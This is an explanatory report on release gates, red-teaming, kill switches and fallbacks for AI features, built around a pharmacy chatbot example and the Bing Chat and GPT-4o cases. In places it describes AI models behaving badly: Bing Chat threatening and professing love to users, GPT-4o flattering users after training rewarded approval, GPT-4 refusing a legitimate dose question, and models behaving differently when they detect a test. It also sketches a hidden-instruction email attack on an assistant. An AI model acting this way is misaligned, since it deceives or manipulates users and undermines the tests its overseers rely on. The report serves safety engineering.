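# Release gates and kill switches for AI features: red-teaming, expert sign-off, switch-off and safe fallback

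## How release gates, kill switches and fallbacks work

A company can limit the harm from an AI feature, such as a chatbot on a bank's website or a written summary above search results, by testing it and refusing to release it, or by stopping it after launch. A release gate is the point where the company decides whether to release the feature, based on a set list of required evidence and approvals. A kill switch is a prepared way to stop the feature quickly, without building and shipping new software. The fallback is what users get instead, such as ordinary search results, a safer model or a person.

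These controls were used elsewhere before they were applied to AI. Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts have emergency stops, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams note in *Deployment corrections* (2023), and software companies have long released new versions gradually. The controls are harder to apply to AI features because a language model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, and because nobody can list in advance everything people will ask it.

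Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to add a feature to its phone app that answers customers' typed questions about medicines, such as whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The chain rents a language model from an AI developer, writes instructions for it, connects it to a database of official medicine leaflets and builds the screen customers will use. The chain expects a million questions a day, or about 42,000 an hour.

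### Before the launch

The work starts with a hazard list of what could go wrong, who would be harmed and how anyone would notice. The chain's pharmacists list a child's dose calculated from an adult's, a missed interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen, advice to stop an antidepressant overnight, and a question about tablets from someone planning an overdose. Engineers add technical failures, such as a leaflet database that stops updating. Google's launch reviewers keep a checklist for a similar purpose. Every question on it needs a justification, ideally a past launch that went wrong, according to *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers. O'Brien and colleagues add that each threat should have a threshold for acting and an action, both set in advance.

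Automated tests come next. The team writes 3,000 questions, agrees the right answers with pharmacists, runs the questions through the feature and has software mark the results. Some are blocking tests, meaning that a failure, perhaps a wrong dose for a child, stops the launch. The team only notes the results of the others, which might check for clumsy sentences. The team has to label the tests before the results come in, because after a failure somebody will argue that it was minor. The developer of the underlying model has usually published a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards at release. The card is useful, but it covers the model without this chain's leaflets and instructions.

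The next step is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find weaknesses before others do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red-teaming has an advantage over a fixed set of questions because red-teamers can adapt to the system and can be experts in the field concerned. A pharmacist on the red team might ask about a dose for a dog, then reveal four messages later that the patient is a toddler. Some findings lead to new safeguards. For example, the chain adds a classifier, a model that sorts requests or answers into categories, to identify messages that suggest an overdose and send those users to a crisis line.

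The last step before the gate is expert sign-off, which is recorded approval by a person qualified in the field where people will use the feature. Here that is the chain's chief pharmacist. The product team can ignore advice, but it needs sign-off to launch. Sign-off means little unless it names the version the pharmacist examined and the uses it covers, so that a new model or a new set of instructions needs a new signature. The signer's position matters too. Google let engineers from its reliability department sign off launches because their incentives put reliability ahead of other concerns. The same chapter warns that engineers tend to sidestep a process they find too burdensome, especially when they are already rushing to launch.

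### What a clean test result proves

If all 3,000 automated tests come back clean, the chain can use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the feature fails a share p of the time, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

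If a feature has no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A feature that fails once in 1,000 questions would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. At a million uses a day, it would give about 1,000 bad answers daily.

The rule comes from medicine. The statistician Hanley published it in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons, to keep them from assuming that a technique is safe because no patient has yet been harmed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied it to AI. If a model passes AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, without a single failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass without a failure 59% of the time. Small tests work well for common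 failures, since 299 prompts without a failure are enough to bound the rate at 1 in 100. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many prompts, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

These figures assume that trials are independent, but test questions seldom are. If the chain's team wrote 120 questions and reworded each one 25 times, the answers within each group would tend to pass or fail together. Under the standard correction that Kaur uses, even a mild correlation of 0.1 within groups means that the 3,000 questions carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, which loosens the bound to roughly 1 in 300.

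The rule also requires the trials to be a random sample of real use. The chain's staff write in full sentences and spell the drug names correctly, while customers misspell them, ask about three tablets at once and leave out that they are pregnant. A clean run bounds the failure rate on questions like the staff's. It gives no bound on the rate in live use unless there is reason to think that customers ask similar questions. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. That comparison covers only ordinary users. Test prompts like these may be closer to what real attackers type, but no large public collection of attacks exists to check them against.

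Red-teaming looks for the worst case, so its results are far from a random sample. When the pharmacist posing as a dog owner gets a dangerous dose out of the feature, the chain knows that the failure exists, but not whether customers will hit it ten times a day or once in ten years. A campaign that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer, they count as one trial, as Kaur points out, so the rule of three gives almost no useful upper limit on the failure rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cautions that finding no risks does not imply low risks, particularly when the red team had little access or time.

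A red-team campaign that fails to break a system can still be good evidence of safety if the same people would very probably have broken an unsafe version. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If such a campaign fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. The chain could estimate its own equivalent of the 90% figure by having its red team attack a copy of the system with the safeguards removed. Kaur writes that developers often build such copies, but almost none publish how often the red team breaks them.

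Asking a model each test question only once can also miss harmful answers, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully on a single standard try, but when the researchers asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The team also estimated how often these rare answers occur using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then corrected the count for how much less likely the real model was to write the same words.

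Better testing methods narrow the gap between testing and use but don't close it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that even a perfectly representative test can miss failures because deployment is so much larger, and it introduced a way to extrapolate from the riskiest test questions to larger numbers of questions. When extrapolating from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive and very useful for planning, but an error of that size could mean 1,000 bad answers a day when the forecast was 100.

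Some failures arise only after testing, such as when a regulator issues a new warning about a drug, users discover a new trick, or the developer updates the model. O'Brien and colleagues add that checks before release can miss harms that arise only when the feature interacts with other systems, and that a deceptive model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The chain therefore needs a kill switch even if the tests were honest and the results were all good.

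### Launching in steps

After the chief pharmacist signs off, the feature goes live for 1% of customers. This is a staged rollout, in which a company releases a feature to a small share of users first and then expands the release in steps. Engineers call the first group the canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. At Google, the early groups usually contain 1% to 10% of users.

The usual tool is a feature flag, a setting on the company's servers that turns a feature on for chosen users. Every customer's app already contains the code for the question-answerer. The app checks the server for its settings from time to time, and if the flag is on, the question box appears. Turning the flag off makes the box disappear, so the flag also serves as the kill switch. Without it, the chain would have to build a new version of the app and wait for customers to install it.

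While the canary runs, the chain's staff count complaints, watch how often the overdose classifier fires and read a sample of answers. They have to look at the canary's results separately from those of the old version. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. Overall errors rise by one percentage point, which is barely visible on a chart of the whole service but obvious on a chart split by version.

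### How much harm gets out before a stop

A simple formula estimates the damage from a fault that reaches live use:

harmful outputs = uses per hour × harmful share × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to stop)

Reliability engineering uses a similar formula. In *Know thy enemy*, a post for customers of Google's cloud business, Brown estimates the yearly impact of a fault by adding the time to detect it to the time to repair it, then multiplying by how often it happens and by the share of users it affects. Brown warns that the result is concrete but not precise, since people often guess the inputs from experience. The same caution applies to the formula here. It also counts harmful answers rather than injuries, and many customers will check with someone or ignore what they read.

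Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the chain launches the feature to everyone at once. About 42 harmful answers go out each hour. Only one in 50 customers who get such an answer reports it, and staff open an investigation after five reports. It therefore takes about 250 harmful answers, or six hours, for staff to notice. Managers take two hours to decide. Phones check for new settings once an hour, so the switch takes up to an hour to reach everyone. Over nine hours, the feature gives out about 375 harmful answers.

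With a 1% rollout, or canary, the total number of harmful answers falls a hundredfold to about four if the times stay the same. Google's own simple model uses that assumption, which is reasonable for a fault that hits 20% of requests, since even the canary would produce more than 80 failures an hour. The assumption does not hold for a fault that hits one answer in 1,000. The canary then gives out about one harmful answer every two and a half hours, so at the same rate of reporting, the 250 needed to detect the fault take 25 days to build up. The decision and the switch-off add hardly any more, but the total is still about 251, against 375 for the full launch. Most of the benefit of going slowly is lost because rare harms are harder to detect in a small group.

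The remedy is to have pharmacists check a random sample of answers rather than wait for complaints. At a 1% release, the feature gives about 10,000 answers a day, and pharmacists could read 500 of them. If 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, they would find the first after two days on average, by which time about 20 would have gone out. These checks also provide a random sample of real use, which the tests before launch could not. If pharmacists find no harmful answers in six days, they will have read 3,000, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful answers to actual customers. This bound holds only if the chain chose the 1% at random and the pharmacists recognise bad answers. Reaching a bound of 1 in 100,000 the same way would take 600 days. Google notes that even a canary for ordinary software has to be large enough, and last long enough, to represent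 the full service, and that this conflicts with the wish to release often.

The time spent deciding is often the easiest part to cut. In the full launch, 83 harmful answers went out during two hours of meetings. A duty pharmacist with authority to act alone within 15 minutes would cut that to about ten. O'Brien and colleagues describe one way to share the power to stop: on Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to halt it. They also suggest automatic triggers where people would be too slow, alongside manual ones for problems that no threshold covers. In one of their invented scenarios, a model begins to misbehave at night while the chief executive is asleep, and the team lead on duty shuts it down without asking anyone, because the plan allows it.

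### Responses short of a shutdown

A company whose only option is to shut a feature down will hesitate to do it. O'Brien and colleagues set out a range of responses between doing nothing and full shutdown, drawing heavily on an earlier list by Shevlane and colleagues. They were concerned with catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but the responses all limit access and apply easily to a pharmacy app.

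| Type of response | In the medication feature | What customers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block accounts that keep asking for lethal doses, or restrict the feature to an approved list of pharmacists | Everything, for those still allowed in |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of questions per customer per hour | Every topic, at a slower pace |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter out any answer that contains a dose, or reset long conversations | General information |
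| Limits on use | Refuse questions about children or pregnancy | Answers on the remaining topics |
| Shutdown | Remove the question box, and bar its return until an independent review | The fallback only |

A partial switch-off stops a feature only for some topics, users, places or functions. In the exposure formula, limits on users, frequency and topics reduce the number of uses per hour, and filters reduce the harmful share. The duty pharmacist could turn off questions about children within minutes of the first worrying report, while managers decide what to do about the rest. O'Brien and colleagues recommend grading responses in this way, with a low threshold for gentle ones and a high threshold for drastic ones, partly because staff learn to ignore alarms that often turn out to be false. A drastic response can also do damage. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability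 Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which engineers tried a risky way of shedding load that failed to fix the fault, and concludes that the riskiness of a remedy should scale with the severity of the outage.

Every limit in the table depends on the company controlling access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it run), anyone can keep running a copy, and most of these limits become unenforceable.

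A shutdown also requires somewhere else to send 42,000 questions an hour. O'Brien and colleagues name earlier models, ordinary software and human operators as possible fallbacks, and they want companies to agree on them in advance with customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous. The chain's obvious choices are a plain search of the leaflets and a telephone line to a pharmacist. If only 5% of customers phone and each call lasts five minutes, the line needs about 174 pharmacists at once. Turning off only the answers to questions about children, perhaps 3% of the total, would reduce that to five or six. If the fallback can't handle the load, people will be left without an answer, and some of them will guess.

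### When the safety check itself breaks

The overdose classifier will sometimes crash or respond too slowly. When it does, a system that fails closed shows the customer the fallback instead of an answer, while one that fails open answers without the check.

Failing open is common because it keeps the service running. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation, as of October 2024, described a filter that failed open for companies using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. If the filter was down or could not finish in time, the request went through unfiltered. The customer's software received a success code, with an error message in a separate field that Microsoft advised developers to check. A pharmacy chain whose software did not check that field would have sent out unfiltered answers without knowing it whenever the filter failed. An optional mode had a milder form of the same weakness.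 It showed text to the user while the filter was still checking it, so the signal to stop could arrive up to about 1,000 characters after the offending passage.

Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on the hazard. A check for rude language can fail open. The overdose check should fail closed, with the crisis line's number built into the app so that it appears even when nothing else works. The same choice applies to the kill switch. When a phone cannot reach the server to check whether the feature is still on, the app can either use the last setting it received, which may be out of date, or fail closed by hiding the question box until the server responds.

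### Going back to an earlier version and returning to service

The chain can often avoid a long shutdown by rolling back to an earlier version of the model, instructions or software, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Rolling back is harder when a feature has several parts, because they may depend on each other. Suppose the last update brought in a new model that always asks the patient's age before discussing a dose, so the team deleted the instruction that told the old model to ask. If the team now restores the old model but keeps the new instructions, nothing prompts the feature to ask about age. Nobody has tested that combination, and the chief pharmacist has not signed off on it.

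A rollback therefore has to restore the model, the instructions, the data sources and the code together, as one numbered set that worked before. In Google's experience, new software and changed settings trigger most incidents, and a changed line of instructions is a setting with large effects. Google keeps its configuration files under version control, which records every change, so it can tell exactly what was running on a given day. Last month's leaflet database lacks this month's drug warnings, so after restoring the old set the team has to put urgent corrections back in. The rollback also depends on the developer still offering the old model.

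Turning the feature back on counts as a release, so it should pass through the same gate and start again with a small share of customers. O'Brien and colleagues call for a defined process to authorise it, with extensive testing and ideally with outside auditors or red teams. They also point out that availability agreements need an exception for safety stops. If the chain has promised its business partners 99.9% availability, every hour the service is switched off for safety costs it money. Their last step is a review of what caused the incident and why the earlier checks missed it. For the chain, that means adding the hazard to its list and creating a new blocking test from the answers the checks missed.

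## Microsoft's red team and the launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot inside its search engine, to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. It ran on an upgraded version of the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT. Ten days later the company capped every conversation at five questions, because longer ones had produced threats and declarations of love. Microsoft's internal tests before launch had not usually included such long conversations.

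### Bing Chat's first ten days

Microsoft told Digital Trends that "Sydney", the name reporters used for the chatbot's stranger side, was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models. The company had begun testing that feature more than a year before and said that the lessons had informed the new version. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that one test took place in public in India in November 2022, and that users had already complained that the chatbot became erratic in long conversations. Even if those complaints concerned an older model and could not prove that the new one would fail in the same way, they were a good reason to test long conversations before the February launch.

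The February preview started with no limit on conversation length. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours and came away "deeply unsettled", as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. The chatbot declared its love for Roose and wrote "You're married, but you love me", according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents. CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* described other replies that threatened to ruin someone or expressed a desire to steal nuclear codes.

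Microsoft gave its own account on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week. The preview had reached people in more than 169 countries, and 71% of testers had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or stray from the intended tone. Microsoft suspected that the model failed to identify which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. The company expected most people never to run into the problem and was considering a tool for restarting a conversation.

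Two days later, in an update to its series *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. According to Microsoft's data, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages.

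Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told CBS News that engineers had fixed the problem in 24 hours, but that covers only the end of the delay. Microsoft imposed the caps ten days after the launch and two days after it had publicly described the fault. In the exposure formula's terms, almost all the time went on detecting the fault and deciding what to do about it.

The caps were a partial switch-off that removed long chats but left short ones and ordinary search. Many users asked for long chats back, and Microsoft replied in a post, *The new Bing and Edge*, that raised the limits the following week to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day. The limits reached 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), and 20 and 200 by the end of the month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*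 (2023). On 4 May Microsoft (2023) opened the preview more widely and dropped the waiting list. By September the limit was 30 turns per conversation, and Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin wrote that nobody reached it, the Microsoft news site OnMSFT reported.

CBS News also found a small error in one of the chatbot's refusals. In a demonstration, the chatbot declined to answer a question about making a bomb and tried to change the subject with a fun fact, that penguin urine makes up 3% of the ice in Antarctic glaciers. CBS News checked the claim and found it was false, because penguins don't urinate.

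### Why short tests missed the failure

A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. At the first turn, the input is little more than the company's instructions and one question. By the twentieth, the conversation may make up most of the input, and if the last few replies were emotional or hostile, the next one is likely to continue in the same tone. The same question can therefore get a dull answer at turn 2 and an alarming one at turn 20. This is consistent with both causes Microsoft suspected, and it explains why clearing the conversation could help without any change to the model. Lesley Stahl of CBS News, who tried the chatbot before and after the fix, complained to Smith that it was no longer fun.

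Even 10,000 five-turn test conversations without a failure would not have put any limit on the failure rate at the fifteenth turn, because none of them would have reached it. Reading real conversations at random is also slow, since if 1% of them are very long, a sample of 500 will include only about five. To study long conversations, a company has to select them by length or have testers hold them.

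Microsoft said in its defence that such sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing" and that it had opened the preview to find unusual uses. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, likewise said the company had not expected people to talk to the chatbot for hours about personal matters. A critic in the same story called the release irresponsible for a product that would interact with so many people. The preview did catch the fault before Microsoft opened the product to everyone, as a staged rollout is meant to. But Microsoft should have found it before reporters did, because testers needed no special skill to hold a two-hour conversation and the company already had complaints about long conversations from the earlier test.

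### How the red team describes a threat

Users could set off Bing Chat's failure without malicious intent, and the method that Microsoft's AI red team later published allows for such users. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which breaks each threat into five parts. The team, which Microsoft established in 2018, had by then carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. The table gives the team's own example, an assistant that summarises email, and applies the same headings to Bing Chat.

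| Part of the threat | Email assistant | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| System: the whole product under test | An assistant that summarises a user's email | A chatbot that searches the web |
| Actor: the person whom the red team imitates | A scammer | A curious user who means no harm |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages, methods and steps | Sending an email that contains hidden instructions | Talking for 15 turns or more, sometimes about personal matters |
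| Weakness: what makes the failure possible | The model struggles to tell its instructions from the text it is reading | The model loses track of the question and copies the user's tone |
| Impact: the harm that follows | The user clicks a malicious link and loses data | The user gets hostile or intimate replies |

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that most research on AI safety assumes an attacker and so overlooks the ways systems fail by accident. They argue that if an attacker and an ordinary user get the same harmful content, the ordinary user's case is probably worse. Someone who has spent an hour getting round a chatbot's safeguards knows what to expect from it, whereas Roose's readers might have encountered the same replies without warning.

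The team chooses its targets by starting from a possible harm and working backwards to what could cause it. For the pharmacy chain's feature, it would begin with a child who has taken an adult's dose, then ask which questions, database errors or filter failures could lead to this. Starting from a list of known attacks would be easier, but many of the findings would have little to do with real harm.

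The team then considers what the system can do and where people will use it. Testing a small model with coded instructions wastes time if it can't understand them, but a larger model may need the test. Abilities that make a model more useful can also make it easier to misuse. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger versions were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also have made them more susceptible to malicious ones. The use matters too, because the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story.

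The red team tries simple attacks first, because real attackers mostly type cleverly worded requests. Researchers can use the model's internal mathematics to calculate an input that will break it, but this takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Real attackers also target the rest of the product, so the red team does too. In one operation, it combined several weaknesses to extract private user data. In another, it found a serious security hole in a video-processing service, caused by an outdated software component. The service's engineers fixed it partly by installing a newer version of the component.

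### What the team automates and what it leaves to people

Microsoft's red team once worked entirely by hand. As the number of products grew, it built PyRIT, a free software tool that writes variations of a test question, sends them to the product, runs multi-step attacks and scores the replies. Automation lets the team try far more routes to a given harm and repeat a question many times to estimate how often a failure occurs.

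PyRIT can use another AI model to score replies, which works well for simple judgments such as whether a reply contains hate speech. It is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where Bullwinkel and colleagues had to bring in specialists. People also decide which risks deserve attention, plan attacks on whole systems and define harms that no existing test covers. They have to judge how a reply would come across to someone in a different state of mind or from a different culture. The team tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training in English alone had carried over surprisingly well to the other three. It is not yet known whether it carries over to languages with much less training text.

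One of the case studies tested how a chatbot replies to people in distress. Red-teamers held long conversations in the role of someone who had lost a loved one, wanted advice about their mental health, or intended to harm themselves. A script can produce the messages, but judging whether a reply is risky takes knowledge of psychology, and often of what was said several messages earlier. The team was therefore writing guidelines with researchers and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe the scenarios to try, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and grade the possible harm to the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no failure rate for these conversations, so the study is more useful as a description of the method than as evidence about any chatbot. Bing Chat had needed this kind of test, with many turns and an emotional user who isn't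 trying to break anything.

In another case study, the team looked for gender bias in an image generator. It wrote descriptions of people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender, and generated 50 images from each. Team members then labelled the gender of each person by hand. Detecting bias takes many images, and 50 are enough only if the bias is fairly strong. If the generator drew male and female bosses equally often, a batch of 50 would usually contain between 18 and 32 female bosses. Five would be clear evidence of bias, but 21 could easily be chance.

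Findings like these are harder to act on than ordinary security flaws. An engineer can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the team may not know why, how often it would happen again or which other questions would have the same effect, and people may disagree about whether the reply was harmful. The red team identifies the risk, and product teams have to develop the remedy. Because a remedy can create new problems, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used for Phi-3.

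### What doctors and engineers found in ChatGPT

A Stanford University study, *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), better shows what domain experts can find. The organisers brought together 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals. Every table had at least one person with medical expertise and one with a computing background. Participants wrote difficult questions that a doctor might realistically ask, and the organisers ruled out artificial provocations such as telling the model that it was a racist doctor.

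The researchers gave the resulting 376 prompts to late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access, and later to the September 2024 version of GPT-4o. Six medical students reviewed the 1,504 answers. Two of them judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

They found 303 answers (20.1%) inappropriate. GPT-3.5 did worst, at 25.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 20.4%, GPT-4 with internet access at 17.8% and GPT-4 at 16.5%. About half of the inappropriate answers contained factual errors and a third showed bias. Nearly a quarter could have harmed a patient who followed them.

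A reader without medical training would have missed many of the errors. For example, one answer ruled out one type of heart attack in a woman with chest pain because her heart tracing lacked the usual sign. A reviewer pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear. In other answers the model cited real journal articles that did not support the advice, and a reader could discover this only by looking them up.

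The answers also depended on how a participant asked. A direct question about whether a patient's health information can be left in a public place got the answer no. But when a participant asked GPT-4 for a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace, it wrote the letter. A test that only asks a model to state the rules would have missed this failure. Models could also be too cautious. GPT-4 refused to give an antidepressant dose for a 92-year-old woman with depression and insomnia.

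The participants were trying to make ChatGPT fail, so the 20.1% doesn't estimate how often it misled doctors in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more useful to a company deciding on a release. Of the 376 prompts, 81 got an acceptable answer from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from a newer model. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since the researchers ran each prompt only once on each model. Even so, a company that moves to a better model should rerun every question the old model passed, because the new one may fail some of them.

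All four models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The method has since spread. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a later systematic review, found red-teaming in seven of the studies it covered and describes it as particularly valuable for finding new kinds of failure that other methods might miss. Some of those exercises involved bioethicists, whom Chang and colleagues had been unable to include in their review of the answers.

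### How findings reach the release decision

Microsoft uses red-team findings in its pre-release reviews. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, published by the OECD, lists red-teaming among the exercises that help the company judge whether deploying a model or application is appropriate. The central red team tests the highest-risk systems before deployment.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the reviews. An employee with a new AI feature answers a few factual questions, and software matches the feature to the requirements for its level of risk. Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through review between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same period, the company handled more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, which could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological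 injury, or restrict human rights.

The red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. The periods don't match exactly and one operation can cover several products, but the numbers suggest that most features launch without the central red team attacking them. These features depend on the product team's own tests and on automated tests that Microsoft runs centrally.

When testers find a problem, the usual response seems to be to change the product. In a review of child safety, for instance, Microsoft found that its image generator MAI-Image-1 could add children to a picture when the request only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

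Microsoft's account of its release reviews names no person or body with a veto, and it gives no count of launches that a review stopped or delayed. The Office of Responsible AI gives product teams guidance, and assessment teams review test results at release checkpoints. A council led by Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets every quarter to oversee the programme. Somebody at Microsoft can presumably stop a launch, but an outsider can't tell whether that person is independent of the team that wants to launch.

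The company does describe two firmer stops. When it deploys AI applications from other companies, it blocks uses in its restricted categories. The teams behind Ask Microsoft, a chatbot on the company's websites, halt deployment if the chatbot falls below a set standard in automated checks of accuracy and safety. However, the people who run these checks also build and deploy the chatbot.

Copilot Health is the closest of Microsoft's examples to the pharmacy chain's feature. It answers health questions using a person's medical records and data from wearable devices. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries and members of the public assessed its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety, and red-teamers looked for unusual failures. The developers designed it to ask follow-up questions, because someone who reports calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight,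 which raises the risk of a blood clot. Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026. Copilot Health had far more expert testing than Bing Chat seems to have had, but Microsoft describes the clinicians as evaluators and does not say whether the launch required sign-off from any of them, so they may only have given advice.

### Whether red-teaming is a show

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and Sinha examined recent industry exercises and surveyed the research literature. They concluded that it remained unclear what AI red-teaming means or what role it should play in regulation. They allowed that companies may use it effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that look protective but protect no one.

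Some of Microsoft's own work supports them. Its researchers found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming measures and of tests in which one AI model marks another. They warned that both can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. They also found that some reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test. Bullwinkel and colleagues list standardisation as an open question.

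A red team can be useful without an agreed standard if it finds specific failures that others can check. Chang and colleagues published their prompts and the models' answers, so another doctor can dispute a judgment or try the same questions on a new model. The letter about brain cancer was a fault under any definition of red-teaming. Comparing products or companies does require standards, and work on them has started. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes RAMPART, a tool that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, and the company's work on shared benchmarks with MLCommons, an industry group. For Bing Chat, such a test could be a fixed set of 30-turn conversations on personal subjects, run before every update. This would show whether the old problem had come back, but it would not find new ones.

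This reply works only when the company discloses what it found. Microsoft publishes how many operations its red team carries out, but that number doesn't show how many serious failures the team found, how many the product teams fixed before launch, or how many products launched with known faults. Feffer and Sinha propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises. Until a company publishes answers to questions like these for each product, its statement that it red-teamed a product is weak evidence that the product is safe.

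## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike Microsoft's testers, who missed Bing Chat's fault before launch, some of OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update anyway. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, describes the tests, the decision to launch and the withdrawal in unusual detail.

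### What an update had to pass

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, engineers tried many small changes to the training separately, combined them into a single model and put that model through several checks. One check was an A/B test, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

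| Check | What it covered | Could it block a launch? | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI named no blocking rule | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it felt | Only as advice | Some testers found it slightly off |
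| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | Passed |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use | OpenAI named no blocking rule | Users liked it |

OpenAI said that only its safety evaluations could block a launch. It also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but mostly to track progress. Its most advanced models went through red-teaming and checks for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. None of the tests that could stop a launch covered a model flattering an ordinary user, because they mostly dealt with users trying to do harm.

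### How the training came to reward flattery

OpenAI shapes a model's manner partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

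The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The update's other changes included fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believed that all these changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

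An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put their savings into a café that sells soggy cereal. A frank reply scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the user ratings make up 30% of the total score, the frank reply wins by 6.8 to 6.2. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.4. The two replies tie at 37.5%. Because training keeps reinforcing whichever reply wins, even a narrow lead can make the model produce that kind of reply habitually.

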